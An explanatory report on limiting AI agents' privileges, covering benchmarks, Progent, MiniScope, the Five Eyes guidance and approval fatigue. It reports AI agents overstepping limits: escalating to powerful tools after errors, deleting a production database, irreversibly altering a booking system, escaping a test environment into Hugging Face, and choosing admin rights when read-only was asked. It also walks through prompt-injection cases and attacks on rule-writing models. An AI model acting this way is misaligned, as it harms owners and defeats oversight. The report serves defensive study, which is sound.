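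| Model | No help | Labels | Instruction | Both | Safe completion, no help | Safe completion, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 40.6% | 29.8% | 16.2% | 6.4% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4% | 48.0% | 21.3% | 6.8% | 11.8% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 3.9% | 7.9% | 2.0% | 69.1% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
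| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

Labels reduced early escalation on every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had almost none without them. The response-time notes did not reduce it on any model, and on DeepSeek they raised it to 30.7%. The benefit therefore came from the information about privilege rather than the extra text.

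On most models, though, labels alone mainly delayed the escalation. In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. Without labels or the instruction, it tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools, got an error from each and then used the same powerful tool, which the benchmark no longer counts as over-privileged at that point. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first ordinary tool, and the call worked.

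Labels cut Llama's completion rate from 82.0% to 45.2%, often because it called tools that did not exist, so part of its apparent restraint came from failing to finish tasks. Claude usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. The benchmark counts this as an incomplete task, but when the task touches a live database, many owners would prefer it to a successful escalation.

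When the same scenarios had no errors, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool only 8.1% of the time. The agent's host software could therefore help by retrying temporary errors itself before the model has to respond to them.

Parkinson and colleagues tested labels under favorable conditions, since the costs always separated ordinary tools from powerful ones. In a smaller test on two Qwen models, most of the benefit remained when they replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers. But a model that works despite some wrong labels may still follow a false one, so labels need to come from a source that outsiders cannot edit.

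### Can a model write its own permissions?

*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can work out in advance what permissions a task will need, which is harder than choosing among six tools. Its benchmark, AuthBench, contains 120 realistic command-line tasks. The model gets the task and a description of the computer's files, then writes a policy listing which files the agent may read, change or run. People reviewed the correct permissions for each task, and automatic checks test whether the agent can finish the work under the policy and whether an attack succeeds.

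A policy that omits a file the agent needs will stop the task, while one that includes the user's private keys may let an attacker obtain them through a planted instruction. A test that counted only blocked attacks would give a perfect score to a policy that allowed nothing.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) measured a similar skill with OAuth scopes. Five models received a list of planned calls and the scopes that would allow each one, and had to choose the smallest set that would allow all the calls. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found it for 70–83% of requests, and two open models found it for 20–34%. Models did worse when a service had many overlapping scopes, as Google Calendar does, and when a task involved several apps. In tasks across several apps, GPT-5's choices allowed 12% more operations than necessary on average, and Qwen3-30B's allowed more than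 twice as many as necessary.

The better models seldom chose too little access, so their mistakes would rarely interrupt anyone's work. Choosing too much access is hard to notice, because the task succeeds and the extra permission stays in place.

### Progent: checking every call against a rule

Progent is software that sits between an agent and its tools. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, designed it to check each call by its tool name and contents, so it can enforce the limits on invocations and arguments described in the first section. The May 2026 version works as follows:

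1. Before the agent starts, a model reads the user's request and the list of tools, and writes rules for the task.
2. The agent proposes a call, and Progent looks up the rules for that tool.
3. Progent applies any rule that forbids the call, then any rule that allows it. It refuses a call that no rule allows.
4. After a refusal, the agent normally gets an error message with the reason and can continue in another way.
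5. After a call, a model decides whether the rules may need to change. If so, it reads the result and proposes new ones.

Suppose the calendar assistant has to email a summary to either Maria or Tom. A rule for this might be:

```
ALLOW send_email
  WHEN recipient is one of [Maria, Tom]
REFUSE any call that no rule allows
```

The assistant proposes to send the summary to Maria. Progent checks each call without using the language model, and it allows this one because the tool name matches and Maria is on the list. The assistant then reads a planted line in an invitation and proposes an email to an outside address. Progent refuses that call because the address is not on the list and no other rule allows it.

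The rule does not examine the body of the email, so it would not keep private notes out of Maria's summary.

### When a model writes the rules

An attacker could exploit step 5, because the model that proposes new rules reads text from outside. To prevent this, Progent uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to compare the old and new rules. If the new rules allow only calls that the old ones allowed, Progent applies them automatically. If they allow even one other call, the change is an expansion and needs approval.

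Removing Tom from the list narrows access, so it takes effect at once. Replacing Tom with an outsider keeps the list the same length but allows a new call, so it counts as an expansion. The solver can determine that access would grow, but not whether the user would want that.

Shi and colleagues give an example in which that second question is hard to answer. A user asks an agent to do whatever Alice's email says. The email contains a to-do list, and one item is to post a summary of recent messages on Slack. The agent needs new permissions to read those messages and post the summary. But one of the messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and the model may propose a permission for that as well. Both sets of new permissions come from text the agent has read, so whoever approves them has to distinguish Alice's wishes from the stranger's.

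Shi and colleagues tested Progent mainly on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the material an agent reads during banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o both ran the agent and wrote the rules.

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Without Progent | 39.9% |
| Rules written once, with no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion approved | 1.0% |
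| Updates, with every expansion refused | Below 1.0% |
| A careful person reviewing the first rules and every expansion | 0% |

On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench (ASB), attack success with the same model fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that on both benchmarks, GPT-4o completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it.

The main results of 1.0% and 3.9% come from runs that approved every expansion automatically, so they are stronger evidence that GPT-4o wrote good rules than that the solver helped. The solver helps only if something refuses the bad expansions. The perfect result depends on a reviewer who, for instance, never grants unrestricted use of a tool that sends money.

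Progent also makes less difference for models that already resist planted text. Claude Sonnet 4 followed the planted instructions in 6.8% of the attacks without Progent and 0.5% with it. The reduction is still worthwhile, and Progent also protects the owner if someone finds a new way to fool the model.

In most failures on ASB, the model allowed attack tools that looked relevant because their names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. When people who knew more about the tools wrote the rules, attack success fell to zero. For a fixed job, such as paying approved suppliers, it makes sense for a person to write the important rules once. Progent supports this with standing rules that take priority over the model's, so a task-specific rule cannot override a ban.

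A model writes the first rules from the user's request, so the rules can't be trusted if the request contains malicious text. Shi and colleagues assume that the request is harmless, which holds if the user types it. But if the user pastes in a customer's message and writes "deal with this", the model also reads an outsider's text when it writes the rules.

### MiniScope: deriving permissions from the task

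MiniScope starts from the scopes that services already offer, so nobody has to write a rule for each task. Zhu and colleagues describe this procedure in the December 2025 version:

1. During setup, MiniScope reads each service's official documentation to learn which operations every scope allows. It places a scope below another if the second allows everything the first does.
2. The agent starts with no permissions. When the user makes a request, the agent submits a plan that lists the calls it wants to make.
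3. A solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers every call in the plan, counting any permissions the user has already granted.
4. If the agent needs a new scope, MiniScope asks the user to allow it once, for the session or always, or to refuse it.
5. The agent gets a session token, which works only through MiniScope. MiniScope checks each call and, if the user has granted the necessary scope, attaches the real credential.

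The fifth step would have helped at PocketOS, provided the real token was nowhere else on the machine.

The solver chooses the scopes that minimize Σ cost(v) × x(v), where x(v) is 1 if MiniScope requests scope v and 0 otherwise. Every planned call must fall under at least one requested scope. By default, cost(v) is the number of operations scope v allows.

This needs a solver because choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately may not give the smallest total. Suppose a plan has two calls, one to list events and one to read a calendar's time zone. Scope A covers the first call and allows 4 operations, scope B covers the second and also allows 4, and scope C covers both and allows 5. Choosing separately gives A and B, for a total of 8, while C alone allows only 5. Overlaps like this are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations fall under more than one chain of scopes.

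Counting the operations a scope allows is a crude measure of danger, because a scope that allows one kind of deletion would score as safer than a scope that allows five harmless lookups. Developers can give operations different weights, but someone then has to decide how much worse a deletion is than a lookup.

MiniScope's check is also coarser than Progent's. Once the user lets the agent send email, MiniScope does not restrict the recipients. Zhu and colleagues chose this because asking users to approve every recipient would soon wear them out.

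In one MiniScope example, a user asks an agent to reply to an email about an event. The email contains a planted request to delete it afterward, and the agent adds the deletion to its plan. MiniScope then prompts the user for permission to send and delete messages. The user expected to approve only sending, so the word "delete" is the only warning. If the user refuses, the whole task stops and the reply is never sent.

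Zhu and colleagues measured how small the permissions were, how much delay MiniScope added and how often it prompted the user. They did not measure attack success or task completion, so their results cannot establish whether MiniScope or Progent protects users better.

Zhu and colleagues also used the solver to audit nine existing connectors for ChatGPT and Claude, and found that six requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, could only read mail, but it requested permissions covering 50 operations, including changing and deleting messages, when a set covering 32 would have been enough.

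*Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes PAuth, a system that derives permissions for specific operations from the user's request. PAuth can allow one transfer with specific details, whereas an ordinary scope might allow transfers in general. On a benchmark that includes AgentDojo tasks and an OpenClaw installation, it allowed every legitimate task and blocked every attack call. Surapani and colleagues caution that it can be unclear which operations a request implies, and that a manipulated prompt may lead to a wider permission than the user intended.

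### Wrong refusals, delay and questions to the user

Blocking a legitimate call does less harm if the agent learns why and can try something else, as Progent allows. Task completion is an indirect measure of wrongly blocked calls, because an agent may recover from several of them and still finish. Removing whole tools is riskier than blocking individual calls. On AgentDojo, a filter that removed tools before the agent started prevented more legitimate work than Progent and stopped fewer attacks, because it could not distinguish a good email from a bad one.

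*Permission Denied* (2026) tested 12 coding agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, under increasingly strict company security policies. The controls included narrower credentials, restricted network access and files the agent could not change. Their effects on performance and cost differed from model to model, so the best agent in an unrestricted test may not be the best under a company's own rules.

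The delay depends mainly on whether a model takes part in each decision. MiniScope's solver and checks added 1–6% to the running time. In tasks across several apps, Zhu and colleagues measured 4.9 seconds without limits, 5.2 seconds with MiniScope and 20.5 seconds when GPT-5 chose the permissions. GPT-5 also had to read the services' full lists of scopes, which added about six cents to each request. Like MiniScope, Progent uses ordinary software for its checks, but a model has to write the first rules and may have to revise them.

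On AgentDojo, 6% of Progent's rule updates expanded permissions and would need approval. In Zhu and colleagues' simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. With the most realistic simulated user, it asked roughly a quarter as many questions as a system that requested confirmation for each operation separately. The Progent and MiniScope percentages are not directly comparable, because Progent's counts rule updates and MiniScope's counts user requests.

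A model generated both the Gmail requests and the simulated user's decisions, so the simulation does not test whether real people would read the permission prompts. If people approved nearly everything, MiniScope would still grant broad access, only more slowly.

### Putting a price on privilege

Progent and MiniScope stop an agent that exceeds its limits, but neither gives the agent a reason to use less access than they allow. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes charging for access and showing the price to the agent's planner, the part that chooses its actions.

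In one proposal, the agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow more for a limited time. Only the borrowed permissions draw down a budget, which refills slowly. Each minute of borrowing uses an amount equal to the sum of the borrowed permissions' weights, multiplied by a factor for danger. In the proposal's example, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering 9.

The danger factor rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, such as Willison's combination of text from outsiders, private data and a way to send data out. The factor is 1/(1 − f), where f is the fraction of the combination that the session already has. With one part of three the factor is 1.5, and with two it is 3. Software outside the model refuses the third part whatever the budget. A part still counts toward f after the agent gives up the permission, because the model may retain what it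 read. Repeated requests use extra budget.

Suppose an agent has to fix a failing program in a public repository. It has already read issues written by outsiders, so the factor is 1.5 and permission to read the code counts for 1.5 units a minute. Permission to write to the repository would give the agent a way to publish, which raises the factor to 3. Reading and writing together would then count for 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute.

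An agent that borrowed both read and write access for 20 minutes would use 240 units. One that read for six minutes, borrowed write access for another six and then returned everything would use 93, including a small surcharge. The second plan also gives an intruder less time to misuse the write access.

These numbers come from an illustrative simulation, so they do not show that a real agent would choose the lower-cost plan. The closest evidence is Parkinson and colleagues' labelling test. Showing models the costs changed the order in which they tried tools, but they often still escalated, and escalating did not use up any budget in that test. Nothing makes a model save its budget by default, so developers would have to instruct or train it to.

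The budget limits how much extra access an agent has and for how long, but stealing data may take only seconds. In the proposal's simulated attack, an agent under outside control borrowed access to eight private repositories before the budget ran out. The ban on the third part, rather than the price of access, stopped it from publishing their contents. An attacker could also use up the budget to block the owner's work.

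### Attackers who adapt and agents that use a screen

An attacker who knows about a defense can aim at its weakest part. The tool-choice tests included no attacker, and Zhu and colleagues analyzed attacks but did not measure how often they succeeded.

Shi and colleagues tested three attacks designed for Progent, with every expansion of permissions approved automatically. Two planted text meant to make the rule-writing model allow more tools, and the third used a program that searches for effective attacks. Success rates rose only slightly, which is encouraging, but three methods can't cover everything a determined attacker might try over several months.

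Some attacks use only calls that the agent is allowed to make. For example, a planted review could persuade an agent to book a worse hotel using the permissions the user intended it to have. Shi and colleagues removed two attacks of this kind from AgentDojo because Progent is not meant to stop them. Progent also does not protect the text of an agent's answer.

Permissions can also remain after the agent has finished with them, as MCP scopes do. *CreepScope* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from checking each call. In MiniScope, a user who clicks "Always allow" for one unusual task leaves that access open for every later task.

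Agents that operate a screen are harder to limit in this way, because a click's position doesn't show what it will do, as the name of a tool like `delete_event` does. Shi and colleagues' version of Progent handles only text. They suggest that future rules could confine clicks to one application or region, but a single window may show "Save" and "Delete" side by side.

A screen agent may also have to choose its own permissions, for instance on a page that asks how much access to grant an app. *Visual Authority Drift* (2026) studies how the design of such pages influences the choice. It counts the agent as failing if it grants broad access, even if the task succeeds, or if it refuses access that the task needs. If the page has several groups of permissions, the agent must choose the minimum in every group, so it fails if it correctly limits an app to one calendar but also gives it the whole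 address book.

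## The Five Eyes guidance of May 2026, applied to a procurement agent

Researchers usually test one control at a time, such as Progent's rules or MiniScope's choice of scopes. But before deploying an agent, an organization has to decide on the agent's accounts, credentials, approvals and logs together. On 1 May 2026, six national cyber agencies published advice on how to do this.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is joint guidance from the directorate's cyber security center, two US agencies (CISA and the National Security Agency), and the national cyber security centers of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The five countries form the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance. The document is general advice with no legal force of its own. CISA (2026) announced it as a set of recommendations, and the agencies accept no liability for losses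 from relying on it.

The agencies advise organizations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They want organizations to manage agents within their existing security programs rather than separately. They also suggest considering alternatives to agents, including dropping a low-value process. They advise organizations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency, until standards and testing methods mature.

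### Controls on an agent's access

The document contains more than a hundred recommendations in no order of priority. Those that bear most directly on access fall into seven groups.

**Identity.** Each agent should have its own identity, its own cryptographic keys or certificates, and a registry entry that lists the roles it may take. Services should refuse any agent or key not in the registry, and someone should regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running. If two agents share a key, nobody can cancel one agent's access without interrupting the other, or tell from the logs which of them acted.

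**Credentials.** An agent's credentials should expire when its job is done. If it needs extra access for part of a job, it should lose that access as soon as that part is finished. The agencies don't specify how long a credential should last.

**Authorization.** A central service should check every request as it arrives. The agencies show what can happen otherwise with the example of an agent that sorts customer support tickets. Its owner adds an outside scheduling component and gives it broad access at startup. When an attacker takes over the component, the agent relies on the earlier permission and opens account functions that should have required a new check. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

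**Divided roles.** The agencies suggest roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator" but do not define them. Judging by the names, a Reader takes in information, an Orchestrator plans and assigns the work, and an Actuator makes changes. The agencies recommend that several agents agree on actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Agreement among agents provides less protection if they run on the same model and read the same invoice, because a planted line that fools one will probably fool the others.

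No agent should change its own privileges. An agent also should not give another agent access without approval, unless the grant has an expiry time and a record of who gave what to whom.

**Approval points.** The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. The agencies' examples include resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records.

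**Logs.** Agents should run where they cannot write to the logs, so other software, such as the service that carries out their calls, has to keep the record. The agencies describe an agent that installs security updates and can write anywhere in the file system. An insider asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, although the insider is not in the group allowed to access those logs.

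### The agencies' procurement scenario

One of the agencies' scenarios combines most of these failures. An organization uses an agent to approve purchases and deal with vendors. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent's output.

An attacker then takes over a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and gains the agent's privileges. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert. The logs look normal because they show a trusted agent doing what it has permission to do. The agencies call this a confused deputy.

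The tool was low-risk only on its own. If it tracked deliveries, for example, it needed only an order number to return a date, but it ran with access to the company's money. Logs that nobody can alter would have helped investigators later, but they would not have exposed the attack, because each entry was accurate.

### A narrower design

The table below shows a redesign of the agent for an imaginary furniture maker that receives about 20 invoices a day, 16 of them for $2,000 or less. The redesign does not come from the agencies, and all the figures are invented.

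| | Original agent | Reader | Orchestrator | Actuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Email, payments, contract editing | Open a new invoice | Look up an order; propose a payment | Submit a proposed payment |
| Data | All finance records, mailboxes and contracts | Unprocessed messages in the invoice mailbox | Order, delivery and contract price for the current invoice | Approved suppliers and their bank accounts |
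| Limits | $40,000 a payment; 25 payments a day | Returns only supplier, order number and amount | Cannot pay, send email or edit contracts | Without approval, $2,000 a payment and $10,000 in any 24 hours |
| Credential lifetime | Until someone cancels it | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Who may configure it | Anyone in purchasing | Two IT administrators together | Two IT administrators together | Two IT administrators together |
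| Who approves its actions | Nobody | Nobody, since it only reads | Nobody, since it only proposes | The purchasing manager, above either limit |

Suppose a timber supplier emails an invoice for $1,400:

1. The Reader opens the message and returns the supplier's number, the order number and the amount.
2. The Orchestrator checks that the order exists, that the timber has arrived and that the amount matches the contract price. It then proposes the payment.
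3. The Actuator submits the proposal to the company's payment service.
4. The payment service, which is ordinary software, checks the Actuator's credential, the supplier list and both limits. It pays the bank account on file.

If the message also asks for payment to a new bank account, the Reader has no field for passing on the request. An employee has to change bank details by hand, after calling the supplier on a number the company already had.

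The delivery tracker now runs under its own credential. An attacker who controls it can falsely report that goods have arrived, and the company may pay a real supplier too early. The attacker cannot use the tracker to edit a contract or send a payment.

Step 3 requires no judgment, so the Actuator could be a short conventional program that submits the payments, rather than a language model. The agencies ask organizations to consider this kind of alternative. Unlike the original agent, the new design can't correspond with vendors, because none of its three agents can send email. The company could add an agent that drafts replies, but an employee would have to send them.

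### The largest loss from one stolen credential

Suppose the furniture maker's finance staff review payments once a week, so a thief with the original agent's key has up to five working days to use it. The key allows 25 payments a day of up to $40,000 each. The largest possible loss is $40,000 × 25 × 5 = $5,000,000.

In the new design, the Actuator holds the most valuable credential of any agent. It lasts 15 minutes, long enough for a program to submit payments up to the automatic limit. The largest possible loss is $10,000, or one five-hundredth of the original figure. The next table shows the effect each change would have alone.

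| Change to the original agent | Calculation | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40,000 × 25 × 5 | $5,000,000 |
| 15-minute credential | 40,000 × 25 | $1,000,000 |
| Limit of $2,000 a payment | 2,000 × 25 × 5 | $250,000 |
| Limit of $10,000 in 24 hours | 10,000 × 5 | $50,000 |
| All three | 10,000 | $10,000 |

The limit on the daily total does the most to reduce losses from a stolen credential. A short credential lifetime helps less, because a thief can spend a day's allowance in seconds. The payment service has to enforce the limits itself, because a thief with the credential can ignore any set in the agent's instructions.

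The $10,000 figure holds only if the thief cannot renew the credential and the manager refuses every false payment above the limits. It also covers only money, and a thief with the Reader's credential could still copy any invoices waiting in the mailbox. But $10,000 probably overstates the likely loss, because payments can go only to suppliers' accounts on file. The thief would have to control one of those suppliers to profit.

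If one administrator could raise the limits alone, anyone who stole that administrator's login could bring back the $5,000,000 exposure in a few minutes.

### A checklist for the admin console

Several of the agencies' general recommendations apply to admin consoles, which the agencies do not treat separately. The right-hand column below gives the closest official advice for each item.

| Console setting | Closest official advice |
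|---|---|
| The console accepts connections only from a private network until an administrator changes this | Isolate and segment systems; use safe defaults |
| Each person has a login, and nobody shares one | Do not share credentials (NIST) |
| Every login needs a second factor, such as a code or a hardware key | Use strong authentication |
| Operators can run and stop agents; only administrators can change tools, credentials and limits | Separate duties; give each role the minimum access |
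| Agents have no console login | Do not let agents change their own privileges |
| A second administrator confirms any change that widens access | Require human approval for high-impact actions |
| A log records who changed what, with the old and new values, and administrators cannot edit it | Log and audit changes to identities and privileges |
| Someone compares the list of accounts and agents with the registry every month | Reconcile the registry with the live agents |

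Some of these settings are stricter than the guidance. The agencies ask for strong authentication without specifying a second factor, and for segmentation without mentioning a console's network address. Their advice on dividing duties is about agents, and the table extends it to the people who manage them. In the four-way division of rights from the Google and Amazon cases, operators hold only the right to use an agent.

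A private network is a poor substitute for a login, as the OpenClaw gateways behind proxies showed. The furniture maker also needs another way to log in if an administrator loses a phone or leaves suddenly, such as an emergency account that alerts the owner as soon as someone uses it.

### OWASP's list and NIST's questions

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice for software developers, had already released its own list of agent risks in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced the list, which OWASP says more than 100 experts and practitioners helped develop. The procurement scenario fits the third entry, identity and privilege abuse, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarizes as agents reusing, escalating or leaking access they have inherited.

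The list adds the idea of "least agency", which Aikido, a security company, explains as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for a safe, bounded task. Least privilege would limit how much the procurement agent can pay, while least agency also raises the question of whether it should pay anyone without being asked. The six agencies similarly advise organizations to increase an agent's independence in stages.

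OWASP also warns that an agent's confident, polished explanation can persuade a person to approve something harmful. The agencies' section on human approval does not cover this risk. In the furniture maker's case, the manager should therefore see the order, the delivery record and the amount directly from the company's systems, without the agent's summary.

OWASP uses the attack on GitHub's connector as an example of a supply chain vulnerability, where someone tampers with a component. This classification is questionable because Invariant Labs' demonstration relied on an overly broad token, not a tampered connector. A company that responded only by vetting its components would still be exposed.

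NIST is further from giving firm advice. In its February concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask how agents can log their actions and intentions in a tamper-proof record, and how to tie an agent's action to the person who authorized it. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports that the concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. The six agencies recommend comprehensive logs and clear accountability as if organizations already knew how to achieve them. For the harder cases, NIST's questions reflect the state of the field more accurately than the agencies' advice does.

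Booth and colleagues also leave agents from untrusted outside sources out of the initial project. They therefore don't address a problem the furniture maker may soon face, which is dealing with a supplier's own agent that sends invoices and negotiates prices.

NIST points to standards that would suit the procurement agent. One, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a program request much more specific permissions than an ordinary scope allows. The Actuator's token could then cover a single payment of $1,400 to the timber supplier, and anyone who stole it could do almost nothing else. Another specification, Transaction Tokens, is meant to carry a record of permission along a chain of people and agents, so that access narrows each time one agent hands work to another.

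### Are low-risk tasks a realistic limit?

Taken literally, the agencies' advice rules out most of the furniture maker's system, because payments and contracts are sensitive. The company could keep the Reader, which would still save a lot of typing, and leave the rest to employees. But the agencies also explain how to approve high-stakes actions by agents, which would be unnecessary if everyone kept to low-risk tasks, and they note that agents already support mission-critical work in defense and infrastructure.

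Later advice from Australia is softer. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) told organizations to begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy and privileges. That is easier to follow than a ban, and the May document's conclusion contains much the same advice.

Many organizations have already gone further. Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), a survey of 1,253 people distributed by the security vendor Netskope, found that agents could write to email at 40% of organizations and change the identity provider, the system that controls everyone's logins, at 8%. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, 53% of organizations let agents work alone on low-risk tasks and required human review for riskier ones. Another 24% kept a person involved in most tasks, and 13% reported full autonomy. Most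 of these organizations apply the distinction between low and high risk to individual actions, whereas the agencies apply it to whole deployments.

Low-risk tasks are also hard to identify in advance. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed a news report about an assistant asked to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. PocketOS's agent was likewise doing a routine job in a test environment when it deleted the production database.

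In both cases, the danger came from what the agent could reach. A better test of risk is the worst the agent could do with all its access, and whether someone could reverse it. This test builds on the agencies' recommendation to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Both agents pay invoices, but by this test the furniture maker's original agent is high-risk, while the Actuator could reasonably count as low-risk for a company that can afford to lose $10,000.

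The test depends on knowing what an agent can reach, and a very capable model may reach further than its owner expects. The Australian notice in July followed an evaluation of the hacking ability of OpenAI's models. The models found an unknown flaw in other software, used it to get out of the test environment, and entered the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face to obtain the solution. OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict such behavior, so the case is weak evidence of how often a procurement agent would do the same. It is still a good reason to keep the agent's machine separate from the payment system rather than rely on the token's limits alone.

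### Do people read approval requests?

Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of the permission requests they see, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports an earlier figure of 93%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

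A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

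The testers were working in a practice environment, so they may have cared less than people protecting their own systems. Anthropic was also promoting a replacement for these requests, called "auto mode", which uses an automated check to block risky actions and stopped 89% of the same dangerous commands. Even if owners are several times more careful than the testers, they would still miss many dangerous requests.

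Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either used a mode that skips permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. Developers who tire of the prompts can easily end up with less protection than if the software had asked less often.

Automated checks also fail. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. In separate tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, it initially missed 12% of attacks designed to get past it, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The six agencies take a similar position, but they do not discuss approval fatigue, which NIST explicitly warns about.

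Anthropic's automated check has also caught the kind of excessive access that least privilege is meant to prevent. When an employee asked Claude for read-only access to billing, Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The check blocked this because the role did not match the request.

People pay more attention when there is more to judge. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections are probably about taste rather than safety, but they show that people read the plans. NIST mentions a similar approach, in which a person approves a "flight plan" for the agent's work in advance.

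For the furniture maker, this supports asking the manager about four large payments a day instead of all 20 invoices. Software should reject any payment that does not match an order before the manager sees it. The limits also need to work if the manager stops reading the requests. If the manager caught false payments only as often as Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, a false request for $40,000 would succeed 86.4% of the time. The expected loss would be about $34,600 (40,000 × 0.864), more than three times the automatic limit.

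If a second approver paid equally little attention and decided independently, the request would still succeed about 75% of the time (0.864 × 0.864). The company would do better to set a maximum that no approval can exceed. It could also send the manager an occasional fake request, as Anthropic did with its testers, to check whether the manager is reading the requests.

### What organizations report

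In October 2026, a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers found that 70% let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Only 49% could see and audit every action an agent took (Zorz, 2026, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*). Asked more broadly whether they had visibility into how AI used their data and systems, 84% said yes.

The security company Illumio published the survey, which covered ten markets (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*). Illumio sells software that limits which of a company's systems can connect to each other, and calls itself "the breach containment company" in *Lateral Movement in Cyberattacks Continues to Evade Detection* (2025). It therefore benefits if customers believe their agents need tighter boundaries. A company that removed human approval for one minor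 decision could also answer yes, so the 70% figure does not mean that these organizations have given up human approval altogether.

Respondents often agreed with the principle of least privilege without making it a priority. Lagonsin reports that 69% considered limiting AI's access more important than predicting every threat, but only 25% named a defined list of permitted actions as one of their two main controls. Some of the others may use such a list but rank it third. More worrying, 26% were comfortable with AI granting or revoking access permissions without supervision. The six agencies prohibit an agent from changing its own privileges, which an agent that manages everyone's access could easily do.

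Raghu Nandakumara, an Illumio vice president, told Zorz that it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and that nobody wants to disrupt the work that made it useful. Organizations plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, but seldom do. The agencies' procurement scenario starts the same way, with broad access at deployment and no later review.

Other surveys have similar results, though they also tend to come from companies with something to sell. One, for the security vendor Cequence, had only 202 respondents. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that 94% were confident that their agents did not have too many permissions, but only 33% had made sure. SecurityBrief UK adds that 34% checked an agent's authorization at the moment it acted, as the agencies recommend. Pogorelec's *87% say their AI controls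 need to work better* (2026) describes a larger survey of 3,600 decision-makers, more than half of whom said that their AI could act on its own.

The Cloud Security Alliance found that 82% of enterprises had AI agents they did not know about. An organization that cannot adopt a hundred recommendations at once could therefore sensibly start with the registry, because it cannot check an agent's permissions or shorten the lifetime of its credentials until it has listed the agent.
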